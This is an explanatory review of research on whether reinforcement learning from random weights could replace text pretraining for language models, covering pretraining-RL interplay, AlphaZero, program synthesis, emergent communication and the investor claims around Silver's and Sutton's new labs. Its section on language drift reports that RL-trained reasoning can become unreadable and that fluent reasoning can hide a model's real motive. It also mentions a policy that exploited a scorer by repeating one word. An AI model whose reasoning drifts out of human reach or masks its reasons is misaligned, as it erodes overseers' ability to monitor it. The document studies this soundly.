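Zhang and colleagues tested how little text can prepare a model for RL, using story problems about zoo animals and schools that required the same arithmetic. The pretraining text contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but its few school problems had only two. RL then used equal numbers of both kinds, with up to 20 operations.

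RL failed to teach the model to solve school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. When they made up 1%, or about 100 million tokens, the model learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations. The models that failed could already do the arithmetic and read the zoo stories. They lacked only enough practice with the wording of the school problems, whereas a random network would have to learn the arithmetic and reading too.

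The 1% is not a general threshold. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of the text but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. RL then improved the model's results on school problems, even when RL used only zoo problems. Ten million tokens were enough when they included long solutions, but not when the solutions had two steps.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training, which is further next-token prediction on selected text between pretraining and RL. By their count, RL takes five-thirds as much work per token as supervised training, because the program must also generate the token and run the reference model. RL on N questions, with r rollouts of L tokens each, therefore costs as much as supervised training on

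(5/3) × N × r × L

tokens. With six rollouts of 2,048 tokens, one RL question costs as much as 20,480 tokens of supervised text.

For a model that already had the basic skills, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the longest problems with the same compute. Using 80% of the compute for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% for RL gave the best pass@1 on those with 15 to 20. At larger compute budgets, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems.

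### Why Qwen gained more than Llama

Large models can also differ in how well pretraining has prepared them for RL. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are similar in size and were each pretrained on trillions of tokens. Qwen's correct solutions gradually became longer, and its accuracy rose on easy and hard maths tests. Llama typically wrote the final-answer box before any reasoning, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It improved only slightly on most tests and got worse on GSM8K.

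Wang and colleagues suspected that the pretraining text was the cause, although neither developer had published its full contents. To test this, they gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training before RL. Llama improved a lot with RL after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of maths web pages. After mid-training on another such collection, FineMath-4plus, it improved only a little and gave the same repetitive answers. Before RL, the two versions had differed only slightly in accuracy.

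Adding long worked solutions to the mid-training text improved RL results further but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and very long answers. Adding a small amount of instruction-following text helped but did not fully solve this problem. After a longer mid-training run of 220 billion tokens, followed by RL, Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. More mid-training often improved results after RL without visibly improving scores before RL.

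### Equal scores before RL, different scores after

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, from across nearly four trillion tokens of pretraining. They gave each checkpoint the same short course of RL on generated arithmetic problems. The table shows selected checkpoints, with four runs for each.

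| Pretraining tokens (billions) | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL, worst to best run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% |
| 34 | 0.5% | 0.0–2.0% |
| 462 | 3.5% | 3.5–8.5% |
| 839 | 3.5% | 16.5–55.0% |
| 2,098 | 1.0% | 19.0–79.5% |
| 3,896 | 2.5% | 61.5–90.5% |

Accuracy before RL stayed low throughout, while the best result after RL rose from almost nothing to 90.5%. The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens had the same accuracy before RL, but the later one gained far more from RL.

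Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. The final checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program could take its number from the second one. If the program ignored everything after the new question, the checkpoint's accuracy before RL was 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Some of the gain from RL must therefore have come from learning to stop at the right place, and two checkpoints with equal scores could have different abilities.

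The amount of pretraining needed also varied by task and model. After 462 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy from 3.0% to about 97% on questions that required looking up one or two facts in the prompt. On programming problems, it brought consistent gains only after mid-training had begun. With SmolLM2, a smaller model, RL on the arithmetic problems still reached at most 3% accuracy after almost ten trillion tokens, but two runs from a checkpoint less than one trillion tokens later reached 54% and 78%.

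These results seem to conflict with the success after four billion tokens, but Bansal and colleagues pretrained their model from the start on DOLMino, the mixture that OLMo-2 normally receives only in mid-training. Mao and colleagues note that OLMo-2's mid-training text includes GSM8K's own training questions and other problems in the same style. A model pretrained on ordinary web text would therefore probably need more than four billion tokens for RL to work.

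The amount of RL also differed greatly. Mao and colleagues used 500 updates with four rollouts each, or 2,000 rollouts per run, and trained only a small set of additional weights. Bansal and colleagues' settings allowed about 25 million rollouts. A longer run might have helped some of OLMo-2's early checkpoints too.

### Representations as well as sampling

Mao and colleagues tested whether a weak model's only obstacle in RL is that it rarely samples a good answer. If so, two models should learn about equally well from the same answers and rewards. They compared two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and the other from five billion tokens into mid-training.

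One set of experiments used random rewards, giving each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability. These rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but training on them can still change a model and sometimes bring out an ability it already has. In ordinary random-reward runs from the mid-training checkpoint, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose to between 59% and 77.5% in four of the eight runs. None of the 200 random-reward runs from checkpoints before mid-training finished at 50% or higher.

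Each of the two checkpoints generated a set of answers, and both then trained on each set with identical random rewards. Each combination of checkpoint and answer set had 16 runs.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint that learned from them | Average gain (percentage points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0% |
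| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set, but only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple tests. That test showed that the mid-training checkpoint's scores changed more, up or down, when both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's answers. It did not show that the mid-training checkpoint improved more reliably. The scoring problem also affects this comparison. When the program ignored invented questions, the earlier checkpoint started well ahead, at 41.5% against 14.5%, and then got worse on average while the other improved.

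Training on the same answers can have different effects because the direction of each update, ∇log π(y), depends on the network's weights, and therefore on the features it has already learned.

Both checkpoints in this experiment had trained on nearly four trillion tokens, so applying the result to random weights is an inference. The Llama results support it, since models trained on two different kinds of maths text had similar accuracy before RL but improved by very different amounts. This suggests that even if a vocabulary filter or a huge number of rollouts helped a random network find right answers, the network would still have to build useful features from them.

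## Where has RL from random weights worked on sequences of symbols, and does it produce human language?

RL from random weights has taught networks to play chess, design other networks, plan routes and write short programs, all of which involve choosing a sequence of symbols. Even a random policy gets useful feedback on these tasks, because the score gives partial credit, a search finds good moves, or the opponent plays just as badly. Randomly initialised networks that have to communicate with each other also learn codes that work, but these look nothing like English, because many other codes earn the same reward.

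### Chess from random play

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing any human games. Its network gives a probability to each of 4,672 possible chess moves, and the program removes those that the rules forbid. The only reward comes at the end of each game, and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After nine hours of training, in which it played 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing any.

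This reward comes as late as a pass/fail score for a maths answer, but AlphaZero plays against a copy of itself. Every game of Go has a winner, so a random network wins half of its games against itself, and its chance of winning, p, stays near 0.5 as both sides improve. A maths problem doesn't get easier when the network is weak.

AlphaZero also learns more from each game than the result. Before every move, a search explores 800 continuations, guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who is winning. Let s(a) be the share of the search that went to move a, p(a) the network's own probability for that move, z the final result and v the network's prediction of it. Training reduces

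(z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the cross-entropy loss from pretraining, with the moves that the search preferred in place of the next word of a human text. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, so 44 million results led to about 2.9 billion of these targets.

Near the end of a game, the search can reach checkmate within a few moves using only the rules, which probably gives the network its first easy problems. For a text generator with random weights, 800 continuations would almost never include a right answer, so the search would rate every token the same.

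### Network designs and routes

Some tasks give a useful score to nearly every output. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a policy to write a list of tokens, each specifying one setting of a new neural network. A program then built and trained that network, and its accuracy on held-out data was the reward for REINFORCE. Most designs learn something, so the rewards distinguished good designs from mediocre ones from the start. The rewards were slow to compute, since training one network can take hours. According to a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the experiment used 800 GPUs for two weeks and produced networks that were competitive on an image benchmark and a language benchmark.

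*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018) applied REINFORCE to randomly generated routing problems, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. Twenty cities can be visited in about 2 × 10¹⁸ orders, but every order is a complete tour with a length. The baseline was the length of the route chosen by an earlier copy of the policy, which always took its most probable next step. The current policy replaced this copy whenever a statistical test showed that it had become better. The baseline therefore improved with the policy, as AlphaZero's opponent does in self-play.

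### Programs made of eight symbols

*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) is the closest of these cases to text generation. The researchers trained a small recurrent network from random weights to write programs in BF, a language with eight commands. The commands move a pointer along a row of numbers, raise or lower the current number by one, read input, write output, and open or close a loop. Each program was 100 characters long, so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs were possible. The researchers trained a separate network for each of 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers.

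A program earned partial credit for output that was close to correct. If Q is the program's output and Q* the correct one, the score on a test was

S = d(∅, Q*) − d(Q, Q*)

where ∅ is an empty output. The distance d adds up the differences between corresponding numbers, plus a fixed charge, usually 256, for each missing or extra number. Suppose the correct output is 5, 9. A program that prints nothing scores 0, one that prints only 5 scores 256, and one that prints 7, 9 scores 510 out of a possible 512. The last program is two "lower by one" commands away from being right, and the score reflects this. Abolafia and colleagues write that learning required a graded reward in practice.

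"Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training" compared a policy gradient with its own method, priority queue training, which keeps the ten best programs found so far, trains the network to imitate them, samples new programs and updates the list. The paper also tested uniform random search and a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising programs. Each method had 25 runs per task and could try up to 20 million programs per run.

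| Method | Average number of runs that passed the training tests | Average number that also passed held-out tests | Tasks with at least one run that passed the training tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random search | 2.5 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 | 18 |
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 | 17 |
| Priority queue and policy gradient | 12.9 | 5.4 | 18 |

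The policy gradient did only slightly better than random search, even with just eight symbols and partial credit. It never found a program that prints a greeting, while priority queue training found one in all 25 runs. A policy gradient uses a good program for one update and then discards it, whereas the queue keeps the program so the network can train on it repeatedly. These supervised updates don't get smaller when the program is improbable.

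The queue also made it easy to learn programs that fit only the training tests. On the task of removing a character from a string, 18 runs passed those tests, but none passed the held-out tests.

Priority queue training starts with an empty queue and a random network, so it depends on random programs earning some reward. Random search found a program that reverses lists in two of its 25 runs, or about twice in 500 million programs, so the chance p that a random program solves the task is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹. If only one string were correct, p would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. About 10⁸² different strings must therefore solve the task.

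So many programs solve the task because the shortest solution the researchers found has only 11 characters, and the rest of a 100-character program can consist of commands that have no effect. The interpreter also ignored unmatched brackets, so every string was a valid program. Abolafia and colleagues expect that writing programs character by character would be very difficult in a language with more complex syntax, where most strings don't run.

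### Matrix multiplication

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero for a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication to a method for multiplying two matrices, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. Even for 2 × 2 matrices, a move is 12 small integers. If each can take five values, there are about 244 million possible moves, far more than the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

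AlphaTensor learned from synthetic demonstrations as well as from reward in its own games. Its task is to break a tensor into simple parts, which is hard, but a program can generate any number of solved examples by combining random parts into a tensor. Training on these examples is supervised learning, although it uses no human text.

### How these tasks differ from text

The table compares the five cases with a maths question that has a short written answer and a pass/fail reward.

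| Task | Choices at each step | Length | Reward | What helps a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (AlphaZero) | 4,672, minus illegal moves | One game | Win, draw or loss | An equally weak opponent, and search |
| Network design | A short menu for each setting | One token per setting | Accuracy of the network | Most designs learn something |
| Routing | The remaining stops | One step per stop | Length of the route | Every complete route has a length |
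| BF programs | 8 | 100 | Closeness to the correct output | Partial credit and many correct programs |
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) | Hundreds of millions or more | One step per multiplication | Number of multiplications | Search and solved examples |
| Maths answer in text | About 50,000 | Five tokens or more | 1 or 0 | Nothing |

AlphaTensor has more choices than any text generator, so the number of choices can't be the main difference. The maths question lacks the kinds of help listed in the last column. A researcher can add some of them to a text task, as Ran-Milo and colleagues did by including easy problems in their chain-following task. This is much harder for English, because no simple rule measures how close a random string is to a good sentence. Such a score has to draw on human text or on someone who reads English.

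### Codes that networks invent

If two networks have to cooperate, their reward can depend on communication without any reference to a human language. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) trained two randomly initialised networks, a sender and a receiver, on a guessing game. Both received descriptions of the same two photographs from a pretrained vision network. The sender was also given the identity of the target photograph, and it sent the receiver one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. If the receiver picked the target, both networks got a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. A receiver that picks at random is right half the time, so REINFORCE had plenty of successes to learn from. After training, the networks succeeded in at least 99% of test games.

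One design of sender used only two symbols, although the photographs showed 463 kinds of object. Two symbols can be enough because the receiver only has to choose between two pictures. The symbols seem to have meant roughly "living" and "not living". Another design used up to 58 symbols. In that run, 46% of objects belonged to the category (such as weapons or mammals) that was most common for their symbol, compared with 19% by chance. The symbols were therefore somewhat related to human concepts, but the researchers needed a separate method to connect them to human words.

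Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what makes such a code resemble language. Their world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One network, A-BOT, saw an object. The other, Q-BOT, had to find out two of the object's properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions, which A-BOT answered with one symbol each. The researchers trained both networks with REINFORCE, rewarding them if Q-BOT named both properties correctly and penalising them otherwise.

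The networks solved every training example in all three versions of the game, so their results differed only on combinations of properties they had not seen.

| Symbols for questions and answers | What the networks learned | Accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 | A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a name for each object | 25.6% |
| 3 and 12 | The meaning of the second answer depended on the first | 38.5% |
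| 3 and 4, and A-BOT forgot the first round | Each question asked about one property, and each answer named one value | 74.4% |

The second version had exactly one answer symbol for each colour, shape and style, but the networks still used the symbols in a way that no person would choose. They developed separate words for separate properties only when the rules allowed little else. Even then, the words were arbitrary. The symbol "1" meant "blue" after a question about colour and "triangle" after one about shape.

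Human languages also tend to have short words for common things. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks would do the same. A speaker received one of 1,000 items, some far more common than others, and sent a message of up to 30 symbols to a listener, which had to identify the item. The speaker learned through a form of REINFORCE, and the listener through supervised training on the right answers.

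With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, close to the maximum, and the most common items got the longest messages. Common English words averaged 3.7 letters, weighted by frequency. Many messages repeated the same symbol over and over.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even before training, long messages produced more distinct patterns of activity in listener networks than short ones did. Training also didn't penalize the speaker for long messages, and a network, unlike a person, saves effort only if its training gives it a reason to. When they added a penalty for length, the average message length fell to 7.2 and common items got shorter messages. However, training succeeded less often, and it failed when the penalty was very large.

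### Why reward alone does not select English

These results follow from a symmetry in the reward. If two networks share a working code and symbols 3 and 7 are swapped everywhere in both, the code works exactly as well as before. With V symbols there are V! such relabellings, or about 10⁸⁹ for a vocabulary of 64, and all of them earn the same reward. Random initialization doesn't favor any symbol, so training is equally likely to arrive at any of these codes. The result is therefore very unlikely to match English words, even if the code has the same grammar as English.

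A checker for maths answers removes part of this freedom. If it accepts only "42", the policy has to write those digits. But the reward does not constrain the reasoning before the answer, provided it leads to the right digits. A policy trained from random weights could use any tokens there, with meanings unrelated to their usual ones. A pretrained model starts out reasoning in English, but the reward does not directly favour keeping that English intact.

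### Language drift in trained models

Language drift is a gradual departure from normal usage. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) encountered it when training recurrent networks to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations and then trained with RL, where the reward was the value of the items they obtained. When both negotiators learned from the reward, their messages diverged from human language. The researchers therefore kept one negotiator fixed as a model of a human and added a supervised update on human dialogues after every four RL updates.

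The trained negotiator then scored 7.1 points to 4.2 against the fixed simulated partner it had trained with, but it did worse with people than it had before RL. It reached a deal in 67% of those negotiations, down from 77%, and its average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, even though its messages remained understandable.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared related models on 500 maths problems and found that those trained with RL on checkable answers mixed languages most, followed by pretrained base models and then models trained on human examples and preferences. RL therefore probably strengthened a tendency the base model already had.

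DeepSeek-AI could prevent language mixing with an extra reward for language consistency. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, consistency declined steadily during RL without this reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left maths results about the same and slightly lowered programming results. Mixing languages is also a mild form of drift, since bilingual people do it too and each word keeps its normal meaning.

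### Does reasoning stay readable under RL?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that drift is a general risk of RL with checkable answers. They define it as the average KL divergence

KL(P ‖ π)

where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt. They prove that this quantity has no upper limit under RL with a reward only for the final answer, since the reward ignores the reasoning. Supervised training does have a limit, because it keeps the model close to a fixed set of texts.

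They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing some performance. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and it becomes infinite if a model never gives a wrong answer that people sometimes give. Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time, and a model is wrong once in a million but otherwise writes exactly as people do when they reach the same answer. The model's drift is about 1.1, which is small for a whole page of text, and all of it comes from being right more often. Very high accuracy therefore doesn't require unreadable reasoning.

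Their experiments are more informative. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using either RL or supervised training on solutions. Other small models then predicted the final answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after supervised training, even when the two versions had similar accuracy. Qwen showed almost no difference.

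Before training, Qwen already solved many of the problems, while Llama and Gemma solved few. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift appears when RL has to produce new behaviour instead of strengthening old behaviour. Three models and one dataset can't establish this, because Qwen also differs from the others in its pretraining. If the inference is right, a random network is the extreme case, since it starts with no English and every task is new to it. Llama and Gemma models from different runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning after RL than after supervised training. This fits the symmetry argument, because different runs can settle on different private usages.

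Large models also show signs of drift. A Chinese news article by Techno 之王 (2026), *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"), reports observations by Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research, who reads the reasoning of frontier models. Words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" became much more common during training. Schoen estimates that they had something like their English meaning about a third of the time and were too vague to interpret the rest of the time. Some odd text seems to help the models, since Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment by Jose in which removing illegible passages considerably reduced performance.

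The final answers that users read may also be changing. Clark, Martin and Mahowald found in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) that frontier models overuse rare word sequences and several constructions that slow readers down. The Physics arXiv Blog's *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (2026) quotes their explanation that training for maths, code and reasoning favours dense text over successful communication. This is plausible, but comparing finished models with human writing can't separate the effect of RL from other changes in training.

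Other results suggest that drift depends on how developers train a model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RL can make a model's reasoning more useful for monitoring it, although the gains were smaller with hard training problems and longer responses. Monitorability differs from readability, since clear English can still hide the real reason for an answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding answers alone was not enough to produce reasoning that another model could follow to the same answer. The reasoning improved during RL when supervised training came first.

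In *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor compares the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to personal shorthand that developed because nothing rewarded a humanlike style. Another accepts that o3 can learn to reason this way, but expects both developers and good RL methods to favour English as long as the strange text is less efficient. English starts with an advantage in a pretrained model because the model already reasons well in it, but in a network with random weights it is no more efficient than any other code.

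### A reader who knows English

The symmetry disappears if the reward depends on a reader who understands only English, because swapping two words would confuse the reader and lower the reward. The fixed negotiator in Lewis and colleagues' experiment was such a reader. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning by training a strong "senior" model together with a weaker "junior" one. The resulting text was more predictable to the junior than text from ordinary GRPO. The senior also used more words that connect or check steps, while ordinary GRPO produced more of the stock phrases found in formatted reports.

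Both methods start with models that can already write. If the policy starts from random weights instead, a reader that understands English can make sense of almost nothing it writes, so the search problem returns. If the reader scores the text anyway, the policy may learn to exploit the scoring, as TrufLL's unfiltered policy did when it wrote "Amazing" over and over.

A person could in principle do this job, giving partial credit for each sensible word much as ScratchGAN's discriminator did. But at ScratchGAN's batch size, the person would have to make up to 25,600 judgements for each update to the network.

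## Should reward-based training replace pretraining on text?

Nobody has shown that a language model can do without pretraining on text, and most people who argue for reward-based training would still use text somewhere. Much of the dispute is about whether text should come first. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case against starting with text. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, have each started a company based on the related idea that machines should learn mainly from their own experience.

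### The local-minimum argument

Han and colleagues think that next-token prediction leaves a model in a local minimum of reasoning, where no small change can improve it even though better points exist further away. They think later RL cannot easily move the model out.

Han and colleagues argue that most text is "passive data", which records the results of human thinking but leaves out the steps. A network can often predict such text without learning the method behind it. From a list of sums like "5+3=8", it may learn where the symbols go without learning to add. They also point to models that number the items of a Python list from 0, as Python normally does, even when told to number them from 1.

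RL then starts from a model that already has these habits. The rollouts come from the pretrained model, so RL can't reward a better method that the model never tries. A network that learned from reward from the beginning would not have these habits, and would keep whatever reasoning led it to right answers. Han and colleagues call this reward-based pretraining (RPT), which is different from the method that *Reinforcement Pre-Training* also abbreviates as RPT.

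The premise about passive data is too strong for current models. DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text included a lot of written-out reasoning, and Han and colleagues agree that a model has a better chance of learning a method from text that shows the steps. RL can also take pretrained models beyond their starting abilities. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of Sun and colleagues' robot puzzles before RL and all of them afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with computer-generated word problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the problems were slightly harder than those in the pretraining text. These results don't rule out a local minimum, because a network without pretraining might have improved even more. Testing that requires a direct comparison, which Han and colleagues made in the game of Go.

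### The Go experiment

The experiments used a 9 × 9 Go board instead of the standard 19 × 19. One agent learned by RL from random weights, as AlphaZero did. Others first learned to imitate the games of the top 100 human players, then trained with RL under a KL penalty that kept them close to the imitation policy.

The agent trained without human games won every game against one trained only by imitation. Against an agent trained by imitation and then RL, it won 66% of games when the penalty weight β was 0.1 and 92% when β was 0.5.

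Judging by these numbers, the penalty seems to have caused much of the shortfall. Both of the beaten RL agents had started by imitating the same experts, and the one with the weaker penalty did far better. Han and colleagues expect that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same best policy. Pretraining might still increase the compute needed to reach it, but that is a weaker claim than saying that pretraining traps the agent.

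Han and colleagues reply that language models need the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its pretrained version, because RL without it produces gibberish that still scores well. But RL with a rule-based checker can often work without the penalty, so their reply doesn't hold for much of the reasoning they want to improve.

The experiment also bears on a popular argument from DeepMind's history. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a statement by investors in Silver's company, Huang and Lin credit the removal of human data with raising the Elo rating of DeepMind's Go program from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A 66% win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 115 Elo points, and a 92% win rate to about 425. The figures are not directly comparable because the board and the amount of training were different. But DeepMind had also changed the network's design and other things at the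 same time, which is why Han and colleagues ran their own test, and it's unclear how much of the jump came from leaving out human games.

### The tests on language models

Han and colleagues consider RL from random weights too hard to try on language, so they compared two ways of fine-tuning Qwen 1.5B, a small pretrained model. The task was to pick which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. The answer for [−2, −1, 0] is [0, 0, 2], because the products of their matching components add up to zero.

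| Training | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 88% | 89% |
| RL | 94% | 93% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers, then RL | 100% | 80% |

The supervised examples gave only the answer, so the model learned to answer immediately. It wrote no intermediate steps during RL, so there was no reasoning to improve through reward.

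This result is a good reason to avoid supervised examples that leave out the intermediate steps. It is weak evidence against pretraining, since all three versions were pretrained. The most accurate version was trained like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RL directly after pretraining, and the pretrained model could already solve 89% of the problems before RL.

Another test used BF, the language with eight commands, and Befunge, in which the program moves around a two-dimensional grid. To see whether models could apply familiar methods in an unfamiliar notation, Han and colleagues gave six models the rules and some worked examples. None solved more than 1% of the problems that required a BF program to sort five items. On a simpler task, copying five characters, OpenAI's o1 was right 95% of the time, while the other five averaged about 2%.

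Those scores come from models of early 2025, so they can't establish a limit on current ones. Even then, they were a reason to use more RL, but they didn't support the paper's conclusion that RL should come first. o1 led the six models, and Han and colleagues note that it was the only one with extensive RL for reasoning, but it received that training after pretraining.

### From small games to language

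Han and colleagues count about 40,000 tokens in natural language and call RL from scratch over that many "infeasible". They propose starting with synthetic tasks that use far fewer tokens, such as logic games with randomly generated rules. The tasks would become harder and the vocabulary larger as the network improved. The network would learn a "reasoning prior", a set of general skills such as breaking a problem into parts.

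To move these skills to language, Han and colleagues would keep the transformer's middle layers, where they expect the reasoning to be, and fit new first and last layers for the vocabulary of a human language. The first layer turns each token into a vector, the middle layers process the vectors, and the last layer turns them into next-token probabilities.

They also propose storing facts outside the network. They argue that a network that processes only a few tokens at a time has fewer chances to learn accidental correlations, so it should look up what it needs in an external memory and write its results back. It would learn through RL when to read and write.

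A logic game cannot teach a network that one token means "coffee" and another "cup", because its rewards are the same however its symbols are labelled. The new layers would have to learn these meanings from text or from people, and the external memory would also need a source of facts. Han and colleagues accept this to some extent, since they describe search and feedback as additions to "large-scale language pretraining". Their proposal would change what the network learns before it sees text, and perhaps how much text it needs.

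Their evidence that reasoning skills would survive the move is indirect. For example, they note that developers often train models on code before natural language, which seems to help. But that training is next-token prediction, mostly on programs that people wrote, so it is better evidence for starting with structured data than for starting with reward.

The other part is an experiment by Zhong and Andreas, who left a transformer's middle layers at their random initial values and trained only the input and output layers. The network still learned tasks such as modular arithmetic and matching brackets. Han and colleagues infer that if random layers contain something useful, layers trained on synthetic tasks should contain more. But because a network can learn some tasks with random middle layers, one that learns language well with transferred middle layers is little evidence for their idea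 unless the same procedure does worse with random ones.

Han and colleagues discuss several objections to their own proposal. Knowledge and reasoning may be impossible to separate. For example, someone who pours very hot coffee into a porcelain cup instead of a metal one may be reasoning about heat or just following habit. Collecting data through RL also takes a lot of resources, and poorly chosen synthetic tasks could limit the network in the same way that Han and colleagues say text does.

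### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly" from experience, meaning data from their own interaction with the world. They contrast this with an "era of human data", in which models learn from human writing and expert examples. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), Silver and Sutton think progress from supervised learning on human data alone is slowing.

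"Predominantly" allows for some human data. Huang and Lin list AlphaProof, a mathematics system from DeepMind, among Silver's successes. The Decoder points out in an article on the essay that AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's form of RL with a pretrained language model.

Silver has since taken a stricter position. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut. He compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He expects attempts to build superintelligence from language models to fail. According to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine what people already know doesn't answer the question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

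Sutton raises a different objection, that human examples rarely contain the actions a learner needs. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that a child can hear that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show the child which muscles to move to say the word. The child has to work that out by trying. This is a good argument about robots and animals, but it doesn't apply to a text generator, whose only actions are writing tokens. Human text shows exactly which tokens to write, which is why next-token prediction works so well as a start.

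### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company has the more radical plan. Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe a "superlearner" that will discover everything, from motor skills to science, with no pretraining and no human data. They list language among the inventions it could rediscover and then surpass, and Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* does too. Both accounts come from investors, so they are better evidence of the company's ambition than of a technical plan.

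The company has plenty of money to try. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that four of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. It appears to have published no experimental results as of early December 2026.

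If the company's agents invent a language, it will almost certainly not be a human one. The networks in Lazaridou and colleagues' guessing game didn't invent a human language either. Teaching the agents to talk to people would require human readers or human text, and either would reintroduce human data. A superlearner might still make discoveries in physics without speaking any human language, but someone would have to translate them.

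### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans continuously on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). Sutton's *The Oak Architecture* outlines the design, in which the agent learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Every part of the agent keeps learning, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns.

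Oak Lab has published research, but not on language. Its first post compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of updating a network, with a method called NetworkIDBD. When a prediction is wrong, SGD adjusts all the weights, even if the error was pure noise. NetworkIDBD learns which signals help prediction and mainly adjusts the weights for those. In the lab's tests, it found the real pattern in data that was too noisy for SGD.

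This result concerns how a network should update its weights, and it could apply equally well to training on text. Javed says in the podcast that Oak Lab does not object to pretraining: "We can do as much pre-training as we want." The lab objects to freezing the weights afterwards, which stops a model from learning once people begin to use it. He would train a new foundation model from random weights with the lab's algorithms, because an existing model has not learned suitable learning rates. "From scratch" here refers to the algorithm, and the training data could still include human text.

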